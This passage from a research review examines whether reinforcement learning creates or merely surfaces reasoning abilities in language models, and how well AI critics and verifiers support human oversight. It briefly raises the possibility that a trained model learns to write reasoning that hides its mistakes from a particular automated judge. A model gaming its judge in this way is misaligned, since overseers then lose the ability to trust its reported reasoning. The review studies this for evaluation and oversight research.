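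Strozzi also trained a verifier, which the paper calls a critic although it only answers yes or no. Given the two visible examples and a program, it predicts whether the program will work on the hidden ones. It learned from the interpreter's verdicts on earlier programs. Using it to choose among the programs that fit the visible examples solved 9.1 percentage points more tasks, on average over six test runs, than a simple choice among the same programs.

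All of this gain necessarily came from tasks on which the candidate programs gave different outputs for the hidden examples, because choosing between programs that behave identically cannot change the result. On those tasks, the critic picked a working program 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for simple selection.

In one run of 200 tasks, the candidates included a working program for 88. Simple selection solved 67 tasks and the critic solved 85. Because the critic could only choose among the generator's candidates, it could have solved at most three more. As self-training made the candidates more alike, the critic had fewer useful choices.

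The experiment was small, using one four-billion-parameter model, one artificial programming language and one graphics card, and each pass@64 figure comes from a single test run. Strozzi also points out that the loop only reinforces programs the model has already found, and that longer training or a reward for exploration might produce different results.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and one that could rule out implausible answers would do better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such lucky guesses inflate the base model's score when it gets many attempts.

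CoT-Pass@K is a proposed, stricter alternative to pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. Suppose that 8 of 1,024 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only 1 of those 8 also has correct reasoning. The usual estimate of pass@128 is then 66%, and CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and passed it as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which the base model cannot have seen in training. The gap was smaller on MATH-500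 and AMC23, where the base model already solved the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues' manual check does not contradict this. Before reading the AIME solutions, they removed the problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The check showed that the base model can solve some hard problems properly, but it excluded the problems where luck matters most.

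Luck cannot explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, stayed ahead of the distilled model it started from on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found crossovers on the same benchmark with other models, so the outcome seems to depend on the starting model and the training method as well as on how one counts successes.

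The stricter measure depends on how well its judge detects errors in reasoning. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to check each one several times. They reported results under three rules, requiring one, most or all of the checks to find the reasoning correct, and read some of the rejected solutions themselves. They acknowledge that scores could also have risen because the trained model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. The scores alone can't distinguish sounder reasoning from better-hidden mistakes.

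They also explain how a reward for correct answers alone can improve reasoning. Let s be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. With GRPO and large groups, the average training weights are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

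Suppose 10% of a model's responses use sound reasoning (s = 0.1), and sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time (β = 0.1). Sound reasoning then gets an average weight of about +1.9 in training, and faulty reasoning about −0.2. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it is more likely to produce the right answer. But some faulty reasoning survives, because it is also rewarded when it reaches the right answer by luck. On training problems that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, typically only about 70% of the correct answers came with sound reasoning.

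This argument is about making sound reasoning more frequent and applies only if the model already produces some, so it is compatible with the view that training surfaces existing skill. The evidence that training creates new ability is the gap that remains on AIME after 1,024 attempts, and this evidence is only as reliable as the judge.

### Problems the base model never solved

A more direct test of creation is whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model never solves. The best-known positive result is ProRL (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. They periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty, which lets successive increases in probability multiply under the reweighting formula above. According to Strozzi's summary, ProRL raised pass@k across the whole range of k and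 solved tasks on which the base model scored zero at every budget tested.

Strozzi replies that a zero can come from too little sampling. In the string experiment, the model solved none of some kinds of task when tested on only three to five of each, but it solved 5% to 38% of them in larger samples. Those zeros came from testing few tasks, not from allowing few attempts per task, so they do not directly refute ProRL. But too few attempts can also mislead, since a model with a low success rate can fail many times in a row.

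Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, in which connected points must get different colours, the trained model solved 96% of problems on the first attempt and the base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

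Across about 3,400 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since a model with a very low success rate on a question can solve it once or not at all. But if training had made no difference, the gains and losses would have been about equal.

Of the 48 new successes, 9 were in mathematics. On three puzzles, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested. ProRL therefore seems to have given the model the ability to solve some new problems, mainly outside mathematics, but taken away its ability to solve a larger number.

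In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this kind of test. They began with 53,682 mathematics problems and kept those whose answer is a single whole number, because automatic checkers often mark differently formatted answers wrong. They then removed problems that a seven-billion-parameter model could solve within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To guard against errors in the answer key, they kept only problems where at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, reached the listed answer.

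Finally, they had each of a large group of open models, with up to eight billion parameters, attempt every remaining problem 1,024 times. There were 181 problems that at least one model never solved, and 41 that none of the 11 base models solved. The problems are not exceptionally hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10. Each trained model's score is the share of its base model's unsolved problems that it solves within 1,024 attempts.

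| Trained model | Training | Problems its base model missed | Share it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

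Some problems came from DeepScaleR's training collection. The model was probably trained on them but still could not solve most of them, as expected of a training loop that stalls when every attempt fails. Skywork-OR1 did better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that its training encouraged more exploration. They caution that the comparison with the distilled models is only rough, because those models had different base models and training.

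Even the modest gains from reinforcement learning may be overstated. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, it has a 60% chance of missing it in 1,024 attempts and a 40% chance of solving it in the next 1,024. An unchanged model would therefore solve some problems it had previously missed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to test the base model again before training, and they expect it to score close to zero.

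A real gain can also be small. Raising the success rate per attempt from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 only quadruples it, but makes a problem fairly likely to be solved within 1,024 attempts. Whether that counts as creating a new ability again depends on how many attempts are allowed.

### Which crossovers are real

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar replication in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the answer decisive. On a test of 30 problems, a fall of that size would mean one fewer problem solved.

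Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, proposes a test for whether two models' pass@k curves really cross. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover. Yang instead calculates the difference between the models on the same problems, with an uncertainty band that covers all values of k at once. Under this test, the curves cross only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

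Only one of nine public models passed this test at commonly used token limits, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as main examples. A model that fails the test may still have a crossover, and Yang finds that adding problems increases the test's sensitivity far more effectively than adding attempts.

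Token limits also affect the result, because graders usually mark an unfinished response wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, which was trained from it. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens. A crossover was visible at 16,000 but not statistically supported, and at 32,000 it was supported. Part of the trained model's early advantage came from finishing more of its responses within the limit.

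Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The base model overtook DeepScaleR and ProRL, which both have 1.5 billion parameters, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. For the other two models, which have seven billion parameters, the results did not support a loss relative to the base model at up to 128 attempts. In separate training runs from another small model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind that starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of it throughout.

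The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Uneven changes of this kind can produce a crossover even when training helps on average. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 1% per attempt, and training raises one probability to 5% and lowers the other to 0.01%. The average success rate per attempt rises from 1% to about 2.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%, because pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100% on the first problem and drops from 92% to about 3% on the second.

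In the models that Yang studied, the lost problems made up 2% to 3% of those the base model had solved and accounted for the entire deficit at large k. On these problems, the trained model finished its reasoning normally but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It still got most of them wrong when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a similar explanation using an idealised model, in which training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one.

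*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports both gains and losses. During ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, again because the problems were selected for their failures. However, restricting the updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which luck in selecting the problems would not explain.

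In a test of models that search for information with tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found five problems that became solvable after training and one that stopped being solvable, an encouraging result from a very small sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports more consistent gains at 256 attempts, but a teacher gave the model guidance on selected problems where every attempt had failed. The training loop stalls on such problems, and the guidance gets it past them with information from outside the loop.

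Longer training may help too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that coverage narrows early in training and expands later, but the evidence so far is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that the second ProRL model had more new successes than the first (48 against 36) but also more losses (175 against 163). In a shorter run of 300 steps with a different method, they found that coverage rose slightly on two benchmarks midway through training, but the gains later disappeared.

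### What a crossover can establish

A crossover that passes Yang's test shows that training made at least some problems harder for the model to solve, because average pass@k cannot fall unless the success rate falls on some problem. Ideal reweighting would instead raise the probability of a correct response on every problem that the base model solves only some of the time, so the trained model would lead at every k while the base model slowly closed the gap. The view that training surfaces existing skill does not by itself predict that training will make any problem harder.

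A crossover also doesn't rule out new abilities. If training enables a model to solve 5 new problems but leaves it unable to solve 8 others that it could solve before, the base model leads by 3 at large k despite the trained model's gains. If the trained model instead stays ahead at every tested k, it may have gained new abilities, or it may have become more reliable at old ones while the base model needed more attempts than the test allowed.

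To detect an ability that training created, an evaluator has to select individual problems the base model fails, sample it again to remove those it missed by luck, allow enough tokens to finish, and check the reasoning as well as the answer. Even then, the trained model's success on such a problem could come from a new combination of old skills. The experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show what much longer training does to much larger models.

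These experiments tested models that solve problems, and critics may behave differently. But if training affects critics in the same way, a trained critic could find most flaws more reliably while consistently missing a few that it used to catch occasionally. Running it again would help little with those flaws. An overseer could catch some of them by also running the version from before training, if someone could tell its rare good comments from the rest.

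## How training combines old skills into new ones

A critic can have all the knowledge it needs to explain a flaw and still never explain it. Criticising the path check from the opening example requires knowing that the program compares only the first characters of a path, and that the names of neighbouring directories can start with the same characters. A base model might answer a question about either fact correctly but never connect the two. If training taught it to make the connection, the resulting criticism would be new even though the model already had the knowledge behind it.

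Researchers call the skills that a model combines "atomic skills" or "primitives", and they call combining them "composition". Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to studying composition because outsiders rarely know which combinations were in a model's training data. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks where they control which skills a model learns and which combinations it sees.

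### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The answer to a Level 1 problem is the output of one function. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and the test problems go up to Level 8.

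Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, saw a function's definition and worked out its output for given strings. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so it had to remember what each named function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the names and received a reward for each correct output, with no worked examples. This stage used only some of the functions. The test problems combined the others, which the model had learned in the first stage but had never been rewarded for combining.

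Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of the same first-stage model to find out what mattered in the second stage. One practised single functions and another practised pairs, both by reinforcement learning. A third practised pairs by rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on Level 2 | Accuracy on Level 3 |
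|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on Level 4 from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised a chain of more than two.

The version that practised single functions solved about 90% of Level 1 problems. If it had applied functions one after another with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems and 73% of Level 3 problems. Its much lower scores show that it mainly lacked the ability to chain functions.

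One Level 3 problem removes the vowels from "htoek", doubles each remaining letter and then alternates lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK". The first-stage model applied only the last function and answered "hToEk". A second model, used to classify errors, labeled more than half of the first-stage model's Level 3 responses as ignoring the composition. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, this kind of error disappeared, and most remaining failures came from mistakes in applying single functions.

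It is less clear why rejection fine-tuning did so badly, since it also trained the model on its own correct solutions to Level 2 problems. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes and makes wrong attempts less likely, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a model whose pre-training data the researchers knew completely. Rejection fine-tuning helped early and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning solved problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

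### From short chains to long ones

The first-stage model could already solve many Level 2 problems given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning depended on this, because it skipped every problem on which all 16 attempts failed. As the number of attempts grew, the trained model's lead shrank on Levels 1 and 2, much as in the crossover experiments, but widened on longer chains. At Level 5, a version trained on both single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

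An example with invented numbers shows how practice on pairs could have this effect. Suppose a model always applies single functions correctly but goes on to the next function only 20% of the time, and practice on pairs raises this to 90%.

| Functions in the chain | Solved in one attempt, before | Solved within 1,024 attempts, before | Solved in one attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | nearly 100% | 90% |
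| 3 | 4% | nearly 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 81% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.0013% | 1.3% | 48% |

On pairs, training only makes an occasional behaviour common. But the same change takes the model from almost never solving the chain of eight, even with 1,024 attempts, to solving it about half the time on the first attempt. The reweighting formula doesn't account for this carry-over from one prompt to another.

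The training also helped the model with a different task. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the string functions and the basics of Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They then applied reinforcement learning only to string problems. On Countdown problems with three numbers, the model scored about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after practising single string functions and 35% after practice that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised pairs but had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. Practice in combining skills helped the model use other skills it already had, but did not supply missing ones.

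Yuan and colleagues caution that their tasks may be simpler than real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate. *Composition-RL* (2026) offers some evidence from ordinary mathematics. It links problems so that solving one requires the answer to another. After training on linked pairs, a model with four billion parameters solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Since the models trained on the original problems could already solve many of the longer chains, the gains mostly show greater reliability.

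Some combinations are harder to learn than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in Countdown by representing each solution as a tree. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) splits evenly into two branches, while a − (b × (c + d)) has nearly everything in its right branch. Models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and remained weak on right-heavy trees.

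### When having all the parts is not enough

Several experiments have found that a model can learn separate skills without learning to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, and the model they trained on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

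The type of task matters too. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that practised writing programs to simulate single effects, such as gravity, could then write programs that combined several. The paper's explanation is that programmers can often merge pieces of code directly, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new idea about how to join the pieces. Even in programming, the model's success rate stayed near zero when a task called for qualitatively different motion.

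*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise conclude from experiments in writing programs that supervised fine-tuning gives models the ability to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but does not extend it to deeper combinations.

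The conflict may arise because Yuan and colleagues' model practised pairs, which it could already solve occasionally, while the model in *Select and Improve* had to begin with longer chains. If that model never completed one, training had no success to reinforce.

### Mastery without success

Qu tested this explanation in November 2026 by measuring two properties of a model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model reaches a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when told which step to take and given the result so far. Qu measured coverage by the model's success rate on its weakest step, because one unreliable step can ruin an otherwise correct solution.

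If a model performs the individual steps well and often solves the whole problem, Qu expects training to amplify solutions it already finds, mainly raising pass@1. If the model can perform every step but seldom completes a solution, its difficulty is in combining the steps. Reinforcement learning can then help only if some of the model's attempts succeed. Otherwise, the model needs worked examples of such combinations, easier problems or rewards along the way. If the model cannot perform the steps either, it probably has to learn them first. If it solves problems but fails tests of the steps thought necessary, it probably uses another method or has memorised answers, or else the tests are faulty.

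Qu's experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 52817 gives 28175 and then 58175, while the reverse order gives 82817 and then 28178. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer.

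Qu fine-tuned three small models until each performed the operations F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy. Qu then gave some versions 100 or 300 worked examples of the two operations combined. All versions received the same reinforcement learning, and the table shows their pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after it.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
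| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both operations, but they learned nothing from reinforcement learning without examples that combined them. With 100 such examples, they solved a few problems before reinforcement learning, which then made these successes much more common. It also let them solve a wider range of problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 18.0% to 48.2%.

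Gemma appeared to be an exception because it improved without having solved any of the new problems in 64 attempts each. But Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, which would give it about a 64% chance of never succeeding in the 9,600 attempts on the new problems. The test was too small to reliably detect a success rate that was still high enough for training to build on.

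Other versions learned F separately but saw G only within combined examples. After 300 such examples, reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, depending on the model. Before reinforcement learning, these versions almost always failed to perform G alone, though they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. Testing each part separately can therefore miss a skill that the model has only in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the parts improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

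### What earlier training makes possible

If reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, its results should depend heavily on earlier training. Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text. Many then add mid-training, a further stage on data closer to the target tasks, before reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used artificial reasoning tasks to control all three training stages. They found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the model sometimes solved the practice problems but often failed. The model could extend its reasoning to a new setting if at least about 1% of the pre-training data covered that setting. *The RL Training Recipe*, Machine Learning at Scale's summary of the study, reports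 that adding mid-training beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on tasks unlike those in training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also argued for rewarding sound intermediate steps, one of the remedies for rare successes. A *Reproduction logbook* from a 2026 reproducibility challenge confirmed five of the study's claims but rejected this one. In the study's own results on hard, unfamiliar problems, these rewards reduced the rate of shortcuts from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version, but pass@128 also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. Rewarding intermediate steps can therefore discourage shortcuts without helping the model reach complete solutions.

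In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how soon reinforcement learning can start to help a model. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pre-training. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from the earliest copies did not improve, and the reported results exclude them.

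Pass@32 also rose, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as a sign that training expanded what the model could do. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen the solutions during fine-tuning, so it had little left to discover through reinforcement learning.

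A higher pass@32 is only weak evidence of a new ability, because many of the crossovers in the previous section appeared only after more than 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found a loss of coverage when they applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B, so prior fine-tuning cannot explain every such loss.

Reinforcement learning on the early copies worked less well on harder competition problems. To improve this, Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times as large, which scored higher from the start but gained no more from reinforcement learning. They also added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pre-training, which increased the gain substantially. Sampling more attempts per problem during reinforcement learning did not change the final result, so it did not make up for what pre-training lacked.

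The same reinforcement learning can also produce different behaviour in models with different pre-training. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) varied the mixture of pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated each model's output on patterns it had learned from that data.

### The Unique Games proof

The experiments above used small models and problems with known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation. The problem involves systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The conjecture is that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. This means an efficient method for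 finding one would also efficiently solve a huge class of problems that most experts believe have no efficient solution.

Human experts had worked on the conjecture for years without proving it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three of them hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of the AI proof spread. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long tried to prove the conjecture, was one of the experts who studied the AI proof. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", in messages that Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after the release. A code in this sense is a redundant way of writing a proposed solution, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places.

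The proof also has a formal version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It is therefore strong evidence that a trained system can produce a solution no human had, since the model could not have found the complete proof in text written by people.

Even so, the new construction may partly combine known ideas. After weeks of studying the proof with colleagues, Moshkovitz described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract included in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). The Hadamard code is a standard tool, but earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with it had stalled. The AI's code, which is based on trees, gets around the limitation that stalled them.

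The proof does not show which stage of training gave the model the ability to find it. The model may have acquired the skills in pre-training and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. But a search that proposes intermediate results, checks them and builds on those that hold up could also have assembled much of the proof without further training. Crediting reinforcement learning would require testing the model from before that stage with the same tools and number of attempts. The same difficulty arises with another conjecture that AI proved in 2026, about quantum computing. Aaronson, who had co-proposed it, did not know how much the model had contributed and how much had come from the software around it.

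### Whether combining known parts counts as creation

Under the definition by accessible support, a combination of old skills counts as creation if only the trained model can reach it within the stated budget, even if the model had all the parts before training. If having the parts were enough to rule out a new ability, a model could never write anything new, since every text it produces consists of tokens it already had.

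By this definition, Yuan and colleagues' training mostly elicited the ability to solve Level 2 problems, which the first-stage model could often solve given enough attempts. On longer chains, the wide lead at 1,024 attempts is good evidence that the same training created new ability at that budget, although the first-stage model might still solve some individual problems with more attempts.

Gemma's improvement in Qu's experiment also counts as creation at 64 attempts per problem, but would probably count as elicitation with tens of thousands of attempts across similar problems.

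Training can create a new skill this way only if the base model already has the component skills. Usually, the model must also combine them successfully a few times early on. If a base critic occasionally connects the two facts behind the path-check flaw in short programs, training might teach it to do so in programs where it never did before. If it never connects them, it will probably need some worked examples of such criticism first.

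## Whether a better solver is a better checker

Most of the experiments so far trained models to solve problems. Their lessons apply to an overseer only if solving and checking improve together, and pass@k, the usual test for solvers, cannot settle whether they do. Although it revealed the crossovers, it is nearly useless for verdicts, because even a coin toss gives the right verdict at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time.

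### How to measure a critic

Plain accuracy is also a poor measure of a verifier. If 90% of solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but rejects no wrong solutions. Researchers therefore separately measure the share of correct solutions a verifier accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages the two rates to get balanced accuracy, on which a coin flip and a verifier that always gives the same answer both score 50%.

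False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. If half of all programs are flawed, 89% of its objections are to flawed programs. If only 2% are flawed, that share falls to 14%, and a programmer would soon stop reading them. Tests with equal numbers of flawed and sound solutions can therefore make a critic look much more useful than it would be in practice.

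A critic also has to locate the flaw. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to math problems in which people had approved every step. They had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical one, then asked three models to judge the altered solutions. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of these solutions but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the original solutions, so they would probably have objected to many of the altered ones even without the change.

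Scores for locating errors depend heavily on the material being checked. One specialised verifier scored 78.3 on an older benchmark and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses frontier models' answers to recent, difficult problems. People spent more than 500 hours marking the steps in those answers.

A model can even locate an error by luck. A typical solution in Mittal and Arike's set has 13 steps, and eight random guesses would include the altered one about 47% of the time. Stricter tests also require the right reason. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies such a test using referee reports on 16 research-level proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 888 model-written proofs and experts' accounts of what is wrong with them. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% for reasons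 that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, helps an overseer decide which objections to read first. When a well-calibrated critic reports an 80% chance of a flaw, there is a flaw about 80% of the time. But calibration alone does not make a critic useful. If 30% of programs are flawed, a critic that reports a 30% chance for every program is perfectly calibrated but does not help the overseer find the flawed ones.

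The most direct test is whether a critique helps someone else decide. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. Other people looking for problems in the summaries found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight model-written critiques. The summary writers judged about the same share of the reported problems valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so the readers had not simply accepted whatever the model wrote.

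*RealCritic* (2025) replaces the human reader with an automatic check, scoring a critique by whether the solution revised using it is correct. This saves labor, but a capable reviser might fix the solution without any help. The test therefore needs a comparison with revisions made without a critique, which Saunders and colleagues included in their experiments on revising summaries. In those experiments, critiques helped only if the model wrote several and kept the one it rated most helpful. Keeping the best of eight revisions made without critiques may have worked even better.

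### The gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues also proposed a way to compare three abilities of one model on a single scale. They called them generating an answer, discriminating (telling good answers from bad) and critiquing. Each ability gets a score for the quality of the answers it leads to:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer from the model.
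- **Discrimination:** the quality when the model writes two answers and its own verdicts decide which to keep.
- **Critique:** the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the less serious one is kept.

The gap between a model's generation and discrimination scores is called the generation-verification gap. It measures how much the model's outputs improve when it filters them using its own judgments. The gap between its critique and discrimination scores matters most for oversight, because it measures how often the model notices flaws it cannot explain.

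Suppose that an answer is either right or wrong, that the model is right with probability p, and that, given one right and one wrong answer, it prefers the right one with probability q. Both answers are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), so the kept answer is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting p gives

gap = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

For a model that is right 60% of the time, verdicts with q = 0.9 raise the score to 79.2%. If selection by critiques has q = 0.7, the score reaches 69.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. A coin flip has q = 0.5 and a gap of zero, so luck does not inflate this measure as it inflates pass@k.

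A smaller gap is not in itself evidence of worse checking. If the same model becomes right 95% of the time and its verdicts stay as good as before, the formula gives a gap of 3.8 points, down from 19.2, because there are fewer mistakes left to filter out.

Saunders and colleagues trained models of five sizes on human examples to summarise one aspect of a passage, then measured the gaps in each. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. Filtering answers by verdicts or critiques improved them, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. But models were better at discrimination than at critique by about the same amount at every size, so larger models still seemed to notice problems they did not put into words.

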